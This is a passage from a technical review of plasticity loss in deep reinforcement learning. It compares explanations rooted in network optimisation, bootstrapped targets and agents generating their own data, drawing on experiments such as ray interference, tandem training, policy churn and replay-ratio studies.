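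The choice of targets matters too. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) measures the share of the initial loss that training removes. An earlier version of the test, by Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), scattered its targets around the network's average prediction, so a network whose outputs varied widely started with a larger loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp instead set each target by adding a random offset between $-1$ and 1 to the network's prediction, which keeps the initial loss about the same for every network.

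Losing plasticity is different from forgetting. A network that has forgotten an old task can often relearn it quickly, while one that has lost plasticity may still remember its old tasks well.

### Decline without reinforcement learning

For their supervised control, Lyle and colleagues took 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and replaced the labels with the outputs of a randomly initialised network. They trained a second network on these labels for a fixed number of steps, then drew a new random network to produce new labels and kept training the same second network, for 30 rounds. The trained network became steadily worse at fitting each new set of labels. The pictures never changed and the labels did not depend on the trained network's outputs, so neither off-policy data nor bootstrapping can explain the decline.

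*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022), a doctoral thesis, reports the greatest decline in low-capacity networks with ReLU units. Networks with about a million weights, a thousand per picture, got better at later rounds. It is unclear whether a DQN counts as large or small on this scale. The 2015 version has roughly 1.7 million weights and a buffer of a million frames, or fewer than two weights per frame, but many of those frames are nearly identical.

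Others have found the same pattern. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports that Dohare and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that plasticity loss tends to appear after extended training on changing MNIST tasks, and earlier in smaller networks. In 2023, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues had found larger networks more robust on tasks built from MNIST and from CIFAR-10's small photographs.

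These controls show that changing labels can damage a network, but the changes are harsher than most of those an agent's targets go through. Each round of random labels is unrelated to the last, whereas the target for cell C in the corridor rises gradually from 0 toward 0.9. The MNIST experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of label changes from that of the amount of training, because both increase together.

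### Units that stop responding

The simplest way for a network to lose plasticity is for some of its units to die. For example, suppose a ReLU unit has input $x$ between 0 and 1 and output $h = \max(0, wx + b)$, with $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the network's estimate is $h$ itself. At $x = 1$ the estimate is 1. If the target then falls to $-9$, the error is $-10$, and one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 lowers both $w$ and $b$ by 2. The unit now computes $\max(0, -x - 2)$, which is zero for every possible input. Its gradient is also zero, so no later target can change $w$ or $b$. Only a change in the layers that supply its input could revive it. Under Adam, a single error can't move the weights that far, but a long run of errors in the same direction can.

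Bordne and Biedenkapp cite a 2024 paper by Lyle, Zheng and colleagues for the general version of this mechanism, in which a shift in the data changes the units' inputs so much that the units saturate. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, reduces the problem.

Many units are nearly silent without being dead. The usual measure comes from Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues adapt it to language models. Let $\bar h_i$ be the average absolute activation of unit $i$ over a sample of inputs. In a layer of $N$ units, its score is

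$$s_i = \frac{\bar h_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \bar h_k},$$

and the unit is dormant if $s_i \le \epsilon$ for some small threshold $\epsilon$. Suppose four units have average activations of 2, 1.5, 0.495 and 0.005. The layer's mean is 1, so these are also the scores, and with $\epsilon = 0.01$ a quarter of the layer is dormant. If all four activations shrank a thousandfold, the scores would stay the same, so this measure can't detect a whole layer fading at once.

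Sokar and colleagues found that more and more units in deep RL networks become inactive during training, as recounted in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). To remedy this, they developed ReDo, which keeps checking for dormant units and re-initialises them.

### Features that become too similar

A layer can lose variety even while all its units are active. Suppose a network's last hidden layer has four units, and each corridor cell at first activates a different one. Later the network gives A and B the same features, $(1,0,0,0)$, and C and D the same features, $(0,1,0,0)$. The output is a weighted sum of the features, so A and B must now have the same value, whatever the output weights are.

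Effective rank puts a number on this. Collect the features of many inputs in a matrix $\Phi$, one row per input, with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the rows vary in each independent direction. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define

$$\mathrm{srank}_\delta(\Phi) = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i} \ge 1 - \delta\Big\},$$

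with $\delta = 0.01$, so that it counts the directions needed for 99% of the total. In the corridor the four singular values are at first all 1, which gives an effective rank of 4. After the merger they are 1.41, 1.41, 0 and 0, and the effective rank is 2.

Lyle and colleagues use a variant that counts the singular values of $\Phi/\sqrt{n}$ above a fixed threshold, where $n$ is the number of inputs. If all the merged features shrank a thousandfold, Kumar's measure would stay at 2, but Lyle's would fall from 2 to 0 with a threshold of 0.01.

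The gradient kernel shows why low rank makes learning slow. For the output weights alone, the matrix of kernel values is $\Phi\Phi^\top$, so it has the same rank as the features. Suppose pictures A and B have the same features, and the estimate for A should rise by 1 while the estimate for B should fall by 1. The two gradients then cancel, and the output weights do not move. Gradients in the earlier layers may still differ between the two pictures. But if the kernel of the whole network loses rank, some errors, however large, do not change to first order when the network takes a gradient step.

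### Weights that grow

The third mechanism needs no loss of units or features. Layer normalisation removes the scale of a layer's output, so multiplying the weights that feed it by a constant leaves the network's function unchanged (if there are no biases, or if they grow in proportion). For such a scale-invariant layer, $L(cw) = L(w)$ for every $c > 0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$ gives

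$$\nabla L(cw) = \tfrac{1}{c}\nabla L(w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla L(cw)\|}{\|cw\|} = \frac{1}{c^2}\cdot\frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla L(w)\|}{\|w\|}.$$

The ratio on the right, the size of a step relative to the size of the weights, is the effective learning rate. It determines how fast the function changes, up to the constant $1/c^2$. If the weights are three times as large, the gradient is a third as large, and a step of a given size changes the weights' direction by only a third as much, so the effective learning rate falls ninefold. With Adam, it falls closer to threefold, because the size of Adam's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient.

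Plain gradient descent also makes these weights grow. Rescaling them does not affect the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, and by Pythagoras each step gives $\|w'\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \alpha^2\|\nabla L\|^2$. The normalisation that protects units from saturation also causes larger weights to learn more slowly. On a fixed dataset this is harmless or even useful, since training usually ends with small steps anyway. When the targets change, however, the network has to learn the new ones with a learning rate suited to the end of training. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, counteracts the growth.

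### The same decline in agents

Lyle and colleagues applied their test to DQN and two successors, QR-DQN, which predicts a distribution of returns, and Rainbow, which combines several improvements. They saved copies of the networks during training on Atari games, then trained each copy for 50,000 steps to match the outputs of random networks on images from the replay buffer. In most games, copies saved later in training were "modestly worse" at this. The agents had lost some plasticity, as the supervised experiment had suggested they might, but the loss was far from a collapse.

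Rank followed a somewhat different pattern. It fell consistently only in games with rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, and in some agents there the features of all screens shrank toward zero. But these are the games in which the targets change least. Without rewards, each target is the discounted value of the next state, so training pulls every estimate toward zero, and the network can lower its estimates by shrinking its features. This becomes a problem when a reward finally arrives, because the network has no distinct features left to associate with it. One agent on a version of *Pong* with rarer rewards made no progress until its features had recovered. This is still a failure of network optimisation, but one long stretch of nearly constant targets seems to be enough to cause it.

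Lyle and colleagues tested whether repairing the network helps by adding ten extra outputs to the last hidden layer and training them to keep reproducing their initial values, scaled up by a factor of 100. This method, called InFeR, does not change the Q-learning update. Adding it to Rainbow improved performance over 57 Atari games as a whole, mostly in games where Rainbow had been far below human level, but slowed learning in a few others, including *Asteroids*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, which people had treated mainly as an exploration problem, InFeR greatly improved even an agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions.

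Two follow-up experiments help explain InFeR's effects. Adding fixed random features to Rainbow's own did not help, so InFeR does more than keep some spare features available. In the games where InFeR had slowed learning, doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the harm, as one would expect if InFeR takes up some of the network's capacity. However, neither experiment held the data fixed. By changing the network's features, InFeR also changes how the agent acts and what experience it collects, which could account for part of the gain in a game where the main difficulty is finding the reward.

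### Controls that point back to bootstrapping

Kumar and colleagues found much larger losses of rank. When they trained DQN only on recorded Atari play, effective rank rose at first, then dropped to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. Using four times as much data did not prevent the drop. In agents that collected their own data, more updates per step of experience made rank fall sooner and lowered scores. On a small grid world, where the correct values are known, the features became steadily worse at representing those values.

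Kumar and colleagues raised the rank again by penalizing the gap between the largest and smallest squared singular values, $\sigma_{\max}^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2$. With 5% of the recorded data, the penalty improved DQN on all 16 games they tried, by a median of 74.5%. It improved CQL, an algorithm designed for recorded data, on 11 of the 16, by a median of 14.1%. Among agents that collected their own data, Rainbow gained a median of 20.6% and DQN lost 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues say that the penalty treats a symptom.

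The controls suggest that the network is not the cause, although these results appear to support that view. Kumar and colleagues re-initialised the network at the start of every round of fitting, so that no round inherited degraded weights, and the rank still collapsed. It also collapsed when they evaluated a fixed policy. It did not collapse when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns, or when they trained the network directly on the correct values. They concluded that bootstrapping is central to the problem.

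Kumar and colleagues start their explanation from gradient descent's mild bias toward simple solutions. Each round of fitting reproduces the strong components of its target better than the weak ones, and the result becomes part of the next target. Suppose one round, including the discount, preserves 90% of one component and 50% of another, and the rewards add 1 to both each time. The two components are equal after the first round, but they eventually settle at $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ and $1/(1-0.5) = 2$, so the first is five times as strong. Under simplifying assumptions, Kumar and colleagues prove that the effective rank of the map from rewards to values tends to fall in this way as the rounds continue. The example also shows that this decline can level off well before a collapse.

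The experiment with the re-initialised network is a serious problem for the theory that damage accumulates in the weights. The weights carried nothing over from one round to the next, so whatever caused the collapse must have passed through the targets. But the collapse was in rank, and a network with low-rank features can sometimes still learn new targets quickly by changing its earlier layers. Lyle and colleagues' MNIST networks, by contrast, did lose the ability to fit new targets, and those targets did not come from bootstrapping. The term "plasticity loss" may well cover two different problems, one in the weights and one in the targets.

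### Plasticity loss on unchanging data

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues supplied a control that the early experiments lacked. They trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting word embeddings) on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each before moving to the next, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its error fell. The two smallest models became worse at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. Larger ones first improved, because the other languages helped, and declined later. The estimated onset, counted in blocks of 5 billion tokens, was

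$$T = 1.3\times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.8269}$$

for a model with $P$ parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula puts the onset for a billion-parameter model at about 1.8 trillion tokens, but that is an extrapolation to three times the size of the largest model tested.

They then trained the three models of 5, 12 and 27 million parameters on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models lost plasticity too. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated, although the two measurements use different starting points. Abrupt changes may hasten the decline, but it also happens without them. The decline began before either figure, since both mark the point at which it had cancelled the model's earlier gains. The paper describes the effect as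 fairly small.

None of the proposed mechanisms accounted for the decline in every model. In the 53-million model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But the 12-million model, which lost the most plasticity, showed no increase in dormant units after the fifth cycle. The weights of the 106-million model shrank between the eighth and the twentieth cycle, while its ability to learn was already getting worse. These findings support the claim that the trouble lies in neural network optimisation, since the experiment had no agent, but they weaken the claim that changing targets cause it.

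### Gradients that fade as experience accumulates

Wu and colleagues offer a theory that treats the changing data and the changing targets separately. They assume that an agent adds one episode at a time to a buffer that never discards anything, and fits the whole buffer exactly before it collects the next episode. When episode $k$ arrives, the gradient on the old data is zero, because the weights already minimise the old loss. The new episode makes up only $1/k$ of the buffer. If the targets have not moved, the gradient at the start of the new round is therefore

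$$\nabla L_k = \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla L_{\text{new episode}}.$$

The tenth episode contributes a tenth of its own gradient, and the thousandth a thousandth. Wu and colleagues argue that such weak gradients leave training stuck near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat. The full equation also has a term for changes in the targets, which Wu and colleagues remove by setting the value after an episode ends to zero. But this removes the term only for the episode's last step. At earlier steps, the next state's estimated value can still change, and the theorem doesn't limit how much that adds to the gradient.

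Their remedy, sample weight decay, draws recent experience more often. A transition of age $a$ gets the weight $\max(w_{\min}, 1 - a/T)$, so its chance of selection falls linearly with age to a minimum. They tested it on simulated robots and three Atari games with TD3, Double DQN and soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the policy for staying random. The interquartile mean score rose by 13.7% to 30.1%, with the largest gain at five updates per step of experience. Favouring old experience instead gave smaller gradients and worse scores than uniform sampling.

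The scores are good evidence that recent data should get more weight, but the $1/k$ effect is probably not plasticity loss. If a copy of the network were trained only on the new episode, the factor would disappear and the copy might learn well. A fresh network trained on the same buffer would give the new episode the same small share. The effect therefore comes from the mixture of data, and in a DQN it stops growing once the buffer is full and old frames drop out.

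The other mechanism Wu and colleagues propose is a collapse in the rank of the gradient kernel. A large enough network has a full-rank kernel at random initialisation, which is one of the conditions in the standard proofs that gradient descent can fit any targets. In deep RL every round after the first starts from the previous solution, so full rank is no longer guaranteed. This is a fair account of why the proofs do not apply, but it does not prove that the rank collapses.

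### Noise and diverging values

Bordne and Biedenkapp measured plasticity and value estimates in the same runs, so the first two explanations can be compared directly. They trained SAC on three simulated bodies (a walking humanoid, a running four-legged robot and a simpler two-legged runner) and added random noise to the observations or the actions.

On the four-legged robot, most runs that never got beyond random behaviour had lost almost all plasticity in the critic, and more noise made this outcome more common. The pattern was weaker on the humanoid. On the two-legged runner, noise left the critic more plastic, but the more plastic agents scored slightly worse, so more plasticity evidently does not always help. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise kept these agents from settling too early on simple behaviour.

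In the hardest settings, plasticity fell most in the early stages of training, which fits poorly with the idea that damage builds up over a long sequence of tasks. On the four-legged robot with strong observation noise, the standard agent's value estimates also diverged, and the agent never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that for SAC in noisy environments, keeping TD learning stable matters more than preventing the network from overfitting to its early data. Layer normalisation mainly prevented the divergence and still allowed some plasticity loss, whereas periodically re-initialising the networks helped with both.

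Divergence may itself cause plasticity loss. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that fitting targets with a large constant offset damages a network especially badly, and inflated value estimates are such targets. A low plasticity score in a failed run could therefore result from the feedback between estimates that the first explanation describes. On the humanoid, however, agents lost some plasticity even though the estimates did not diverge.

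### Whether the cause is still joint

One can object that the cause is still the combination of networks and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning supplies the changing targets even if networks alone can lose plasticity. Comparing the parts supports this objection. Neither a table nor a set of linear features can lose plasticity, because their gradient kernels never change. A network trained on fixed labels loses plasticity only slowly, judging by the language models. The loss becomes a practical problem when a network that can lose plasticity is trained on targets that keep changing.

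A defender of the network explanation can accept all this and still claim that, in practice, one can repair the network and leave the reinforcement learning as it is. InFeR's results on *Montezuma's Revenge* are the best support for that claim here. But Kumar and colleagues eliminated rank collapse by replacing the bootstrapped targets and leaving the network as it was. When a problem requires two causes together, removing either one fixes it, so a successful fix doesn't show which of them is responsible.

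The supervised controls also leave out feedback from the network to its own targets, which may matter a great deal. The random labels in the MNIST experiment would have been the same whatever the network learned, whereas an agent's targets depend on its network. If that network can no longer distinguish two states, the targets it produces don't distinguish them either. A sharper test would record every input and target that an agent meets during training, then train a fresh network on the recording in the same order. If the second network lost as much plasticity as the agent's, a changing sequence would be enough to cause the loss without feedback. A difference between the two networks, however, could also come from the agent's control over which data it collects, because the recording would fix the inputs as well as the targets.

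## The view that the cause is an agent generating its own training data

The third explanation attributes this behavior to the agent's control over its own data. The agent's policy determines which states it visits, and therefore both what the network trains on and where it has to be accurate. A supervised learner doesn't change its own test set, and people who hold this view think the loop from policy to data and back is what makes deep RL a distinct subject. Their best evidence comes from experiments that show problems without bootstrapping, or that compare identical networks on identical data.

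### Two skills that share a weight

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed a problem so small that they could solve its learning dynamics exactly. Suppose a robot starts each episode in one of two rooms, equally often, and makes a single move. Left earns a reward of 1 in the first room and right earns 1 in the second. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities that the robot makes the right choice in each room. Its policy has three weights:

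$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_3), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2 - \theta_3), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The first two weights each affect one room. The third is a general preference for moving left, which helps in the first room and hurts in the second, so learning the two rooms pushes this weight in opposite directions. The cosine of the angle between the two rooms' gradients is always $-1/2$.

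The robot learns by REINFORCE, and an unrewarded move has a return of zero and so teaches it nothing. If it moves left in the first room 10% of the time, it learns from only 10% of its visits there. A skill that has improved therefore brings in more useful data about itself. With small steps, averaged over the robot's own behaviour, the skills change at the rates

$$\dot J_1 = a(2a - b), \qquad \dot J_2 = b(2b - a), \qquad a = J_1(1-J_1), \quad b = J_2(1-J_2).$$

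If $J_1 = 0.1$ and $J_2 = 0.3$, then $a = 0.09$ and $b = 0.21$. The second skill rises at a rate of 0.069 and the first falls at 0.003. Visits to the first room still push $J_1$ up, but rewards in the second room come three times as often and pull the shared weight the other way. Schaul and colleagues call a region where one skill rises while the other falls winner-take-all. If both skills start near zero and all directions from there are equally likely, the robot starts in such a region about 59% of the time.

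The plateau comes afterwards, as $J_2$ approaches 1. The gradient of $J_2$ vanishes, and the second skill stops suppressing the first. By then $J_1$ may have dropped to 0.01, so only one visit in a hundred to the first room earns a reward. With $J_1 = 0.01$ and $J_2 = 0.99$, total performance improves at a rate of about 0.0002, compared with 0.125 when both skills are at one half. With eight rooms and eight actions, the agent typically learned a few skills together and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau took exponentially longer to leave than the one before.

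The effect needs both the competition and the link between skill and data. It disappeared when each room had a separate network or table, which removes the competition. It also disappeared when the robot moved at random during training or learned from correct labels, either of which removes the link. With labels, the same starting point gives rates of 0.099 and 0.105, so both skills improve although their gradients conflict as much as before. For a skill at level $u$, the gradient is proportional to $1-u$ with labels and to $u(1-u)$ with REINFORCE. The extra factor of $u$ arises because the robot collects its own data, and this factor stops learning when a skill is near zero.

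This leads to nearly the opposite advice from the deadly triad, in which off-policy data are a danger. Here, mixing in 10% random moves guarantees some reward even in a room where the policy performs very badly. Schaul and colleagues write that this surprised some of them.

It is less clear how much ray interference explains in practice. A linear model with one shared weight can produce it, so it is not specific to deep networks. Making the policy network deeper or wider did not change the result. Schaul and colleagues suggest that some Atari plateaus come from competing skills, such as avoiding ghosts and eating them in *Ms. Pac-Man*, but they did not test this, and they note that many deep RL agents show no plateaus. Plateaus also have other explanations, since deep linear networks trained on fixed labels learn one component at a time too.

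### Two agents and one stream of data

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested the loop more directly by training two agents on the same data and letting only one of them choose it. The idea came from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

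The tandem experiment trains two Double DQN agents with the same architecture but different initial weights. The active agent plays the game, fills a replay buffer and trains on batches from it as usual. The passive agent trains on the same batches in the same order and plays only for evaluation.

Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data that the active agent learned from. This happened across 57 Atari games, on smaller control tasks and with R2D2, a much larger recurrent agent. After 100 million steps, the two Atari agents assigned the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of the states that the active agent visited. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent also overestimated some values by a large and growing amount.

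The passive agent has no way to correct its own errors. Suppose it estimates the value of moving left from D at 1.05, when the true value is 0.81 and moving right is worth 1. An agent that acted on this estimate would move left, reach C, and lower the estimate. The passive agent instead trains on the experience of an active agent that moves right, so its estimate stays too high and it moves left whenever it plays. Random exploration by the active agent helps very little. In a game with 18 actions and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the active agent takes any particular non-greedy action about once in 1,800 visits to a state. Acting corrects only overestimates, though, because an agent avoids the actions it undervalues.

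To test whether different initial weights explained the gap, Ostrovski and colleagues also ran a forked version. They trained one agent normally, froze its policy, and then trained a copy with identical weights passively on data from the frozen policy. At the fork, the copy's policy was the same as the one generating its data. In all but the easiest games, the copy's performance still fell rapidly from the level it had already reached.

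Further variations bear on bootstrapping, data and the network in turn.

| Change to the experiment | Result for the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It uses the active agent's targets | No more overestimation than in the active agent, but most of the gap remains |
| After a fork, it fits actual returns without bootstrapping | Its policy still collapses |
| The active agent explores more | The gap narrows |
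| It draws from a larger buffer | The decline mostly slows down |
| 10–20% of its data are its own | The gap narrows substantially |
| Half of its data are its own | The gap disappears |
| Both networks are wider (small control tasks) | The gap narrows |
| Both networks are deeper (small control tasks) | The gap widens |
| It trains only its output layer, on the active agent's features | The gap disappears |

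The first two rows are evidence against the deadly triad as the explanation. Bootstrapping makes the errors larger, but the policy fails even without it. The first row is also close to a test that would separate the effect of a changing sequence of targets from the effect of feedback, since both networks receive identical inputs and targets throughout. The sequence was evidently learnable, because the active agent learned from it. But Ostrovski and colleagues measured how well the agents played, and a passive agent can play badly without having lost any plasticity.

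The last row shows that the data are only part of the cause. When the passive agent uses the active agent's features, it is a linear learner, and it does as well as the active agent on the same limited data. A network that can change all its layers extrapolates wrongly to actions that the data rarely contain. The tandem effect is therefore closer than ray interference to being a product of combining deep learning with reinforcement learning. The forked network that fitted actual returns had a small error on the data, which counts as success in supervised learning, but it failed because its policy then chose actions whose values the data hardly constrained.

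In this experiment, an agent learns badly because it doesn't collect its own data, whereas in ray interference it learns badly because it does. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep RL for control is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data. That is probably too strong, since Agarwal and colleagues had good results in 2020 from training on all 200 million frames of recorded play. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the dataset. If so, a fixed dataset may be fine when it covers enough actions.

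### Policy churn

The collapse after a fork is less surprising given how fast a greedy policy changes. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared the greedy actions of Double DQN just before and just after a single gradient step on 32 transitions. The greedy action changed in about 9% of the states sampled from the buffer, and in about 6% for R2D2. At roughly 10% per update, the greedy action in an average state would change about a million times over ten million updates.

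When more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, were asked how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, their median guess was 1,000. For comparison, a network learning to classify handwritten digits changed its label for the average picture about ten times over its whole training. Most of the changes in the agent's greedy actions can't be improvements, because in *Pong* about 5% of actions still changed at each step after performance had stopped rising.

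This happens partly because actions often have nearly equal values, as they do at the last cell of the corridor, so a small side effect of an update elsewhere can change which action the agent chooses. An algorithm that widens the differences between action values reduced churn substantially.

Schaul and colleagues trained agents normally for 50 million frames and then fixed the distribution of data. Churn stayed high, which suggests that the agent's control over its data was not the cause. Churn also stayed high when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns. Only a switch to linear function approximation made a large difference. They argue that churn requires both noisy updates and a non-linear network, in which each step can affect every state.

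So the data loop does not cause churn, but churn affects what data the agent collects. Even a purely greedy agent tries many different actions if its preferences keep changing. Schaul and colleagues stopped random actions after the first 2% of training by setting $\epsilon$ to zero, and Double DQN still did well in many Atari games. They then made the agent act with its target network, which changes only once every 120,000 frames. This sometimes lowered scores when the agent also took random actions, and performance collapsed in most games when it did not.

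This is good evidence that churn can replace deliberate exploration. Churn may also help with self-correction, since an agent has to try an overvalued action to discover its mistake. But far less churn is enough for most of the benefit. Schaul and colleagues showed this by using a separate network to choose actions and copying the weights into it only about once every 1,000 updates.

### The chain effect and its remedy

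Churn may also compound. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) distinguishes value churn, the unintended change in a critic's estimates outside the training batch, from policy churn, the same kind of change in an actor's choices. The gradient kernel determines how far a step on one batch changes the critic's estimates elsewhere. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor then learns from the altered values, and its own update changes its actions in other states. The critic's next targets depend on those actions and values, so both errors carry into the next update. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect.

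The derivation gives the error terms for two consecutive updates but does not prove that the errors build up over many. In TD3 and SAC, the difference between current and older networks grew with the number of updates separating them, then levelled off. Some growth would appear in healthy learning too, because a network changes as it learns.

Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch $B'$ from the buffer and penalises changes there:

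$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta_t, B) + \frac{\lambda}{|B'|}\sum_{(\bar s,\bar a)\in B'} \big(Q_{\theta_t}(\bar s,\bar a) - Q_{\theta_{t-1}}(\bar s,\bar a)\big)^2.$$

CHAIN penalizes the change from the previous update as a substitute for the change the coming update will cause, which can't be measured until the new weights exist. A similar penalty works on policies. Tang and Berseth tested both on 20 online tasks and eight recorded datasets. The table gives some results for the policy penalty, with standard errors. PPO is a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each round of training changes the policy. Its networks here are four times the usual width. IQL and AWAC learn from recorded data.

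| Algorithm and task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 3,014 ± 224 | 4,917 ± 109 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 2,998 ± 238 | 4,831 ± 231 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 3,795 ± 208 | 4,668 ± 234 |
| IQL, large maze ("play" data) | 42.0 ± 4.5 | 50.0 ± 4.6 |
| IQL, large maze ("diverse" data) | 30.3 ± 3.6 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |
| AWAC, pen manipulation (human data) | 81.1 ± 13.5 | 99.7 ± 2.0 |

The gains for PPO are large compared with the errors, while those on recorded data are mostly small or uncertain. Neither result is strong evidence for the cycle. Tang and Berseth point out that IQL has churn but no explicit chain effect, because it trains its value networks without using its policy. The penalty still seems to help on most of IQL's tasks. Penalising value churn and policy churn together also did not easily improve on penalising one alone. The penalty may work simply because it stops updates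 from disturbing what the network has already learned.

Smaller steps should also reduce churn, but Tang and Berseth conclude that slower learning is not a substitute for their penalty. This holds for TD3, where halving the learning rate lowered the score on Walker2d from 4,059 to 2,775. It looks doubtful for Double DQN, where the same change raised the score from 15.1 to 19.3 on *Asterix* and from 49.2 to 55.8 on *Freeway*.

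CHAIN's gains are consistent with the finding that churn helps exploration. CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it, and the Double DQN agents in these experiments always took at least 10% of their actions at random, which gave them another source of variety.

### Good experience that the policy does not use

If an agent's data were the main obstacle, one would expect it to learn well once it had found good behaviour. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, argues that this often fails to happen. His measure compares the agent's policy with the best behaviour it has ever recorded. In a deterministic environment, this "experience optimal policy" replays the action sequence with the highest return in the complete history $D^\infty$:

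$$\hat\pi^* = \arg\max_{\langle a_0,\dots,a_T\rangle \in D^\infty} \sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t), \qquad \text{gap} = V^{\hat\pi^*}(s_0) - V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0).$$

Suppose the corridor robot has reached the exit at least once, but its current policy gets there in 40% of episodes. Without discounting, the gap is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, and Berseth would blame optimisation. If the robot has never reached the exit, the best recorded return and the gap are both 0, and he would blame exploration.

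Berseth reports that, across a range of environments and algorithms, the best experience was two to three times as good as the learned policy. In many environments, this gap was larger than the policy's total improvement since the start of training. In a post on the same work, he adds two estimates that depend less on a single lucky episode. One averages the top 5% of all experience, and the other averages the top 5% of what is still in the replay buffer. The gap remained with DQN on several Atari games and did not shrink with longer training.

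Part of any such gap comes from selecting the best episodes. Suppose a policy never changes and its returns vary only by luck, following a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 30. The best of 10,000 episodes would score about 216 on average, and the top 5% would average about 162, even though the agent could learn nothing from them. The problem is milder in a deterministic game, where the agent could repeat its best sequence of actions. Berseth's most convincing case is a deterministic version of *Space Invaders*, where he also found a large gap, even when the learned policy acted deterministically. Elsewhere, a fairer baseline would be the top 5% of new episodes from the frozen policy.

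He also found that the gap grew when he gave agents a bonus reward for exploring, and took this as a sign that better exploration will be wasted on policies that can't learn from it. But the bonus changes what the agent is training for, so a policy that gives up some score to collect it falls further behind the best recorded score even if optimisation is working.

A small gap is also ambiguous. A robot whose network can no longer tell the cells apart may never reach the exit, and the measure would then count a fault in the network as a failure of exploration.

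The measure shows that finding good behaviour is not enough, which counts against the idea that agents fail mainly because they never see anything worth learning. But it doesn't show that the optimiser is at fault, and Berseth says it is unclear whether the gap comes from the distribution of the data or from optimisation. The passive agents in the tandem experiment trained on experience far better than their own play, so by his rule they have an optimisation problem. Yet switching to the optimiser Adam left the tandem effect unchanged, and extra updates on the same data made the passive agents worse. They caught up with their twins when half of their data came from their own play.

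## Why more updates on the same experience can make an agent worse

Like the passive agents in the tandem experiment, an agent that collects its own data can get worse when its replay ratio, the number of gradient updates per step of experience, is too high. This matters in practice because raising the ratio is the obvious way to learn from little experience, for instance on a real robot, where each step is slow and expensive.

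Extra updates are safe when the values are stored in a table. Once the corridor robot has tried all eight moves, it can replay the eight stored transitions until its values are exact, and further passes change nothing. A supervised network can overfit if it trains too long on a few pictures, but early stopping limits the harm by keeping the weights that did best on labelled pictures held back from training.

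Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in deep RL. They trained SAC on ten simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum score per episode is 1,000. The table gives interquartile mean scores. For the last column, they re-initialised the agent's networks every 200,000 steps.

| Updates per step | SAC | SAC with resets |
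|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

The difference in the first row is within the margin of error, but the difference at 32 updates per step is far outside it. A modest increase can still help. *AltNet* (2025) reports that SAC improved when updates per step rose from 1 to 8 and did much worse at 32.

### What each explanation leads one to expect

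If bootstrapping is the cause, a high ratio of updates to environment steps lets errors compound over more updates before new experience corrects them. Suppose the estimate for an untried action grows by 1% at every update, and the agent tries the action after 20 steps. By then the estimate has grown by 22% with one update per step, and about 580-fold with 32. Value estimates should therefore go outside the possible range, and limiting them should restore learning without replacing the network.

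If training gradually reduces a network's ability to learn, a high ratio of updates to new experience exhausts that ability before much of the data has arrived. A newly initialized network should then learn well from the same data, and the original network could lose its ability to learn even while its value estimates look sensible.

If extra updates hurt the agent because it controls its own data, they do so by producing a policy that collects poor experience. A fresh agent should then learn little from that experience, and agents that train on identical data should not get worse as the ratio of updates to experience rises.

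### The primacy bias

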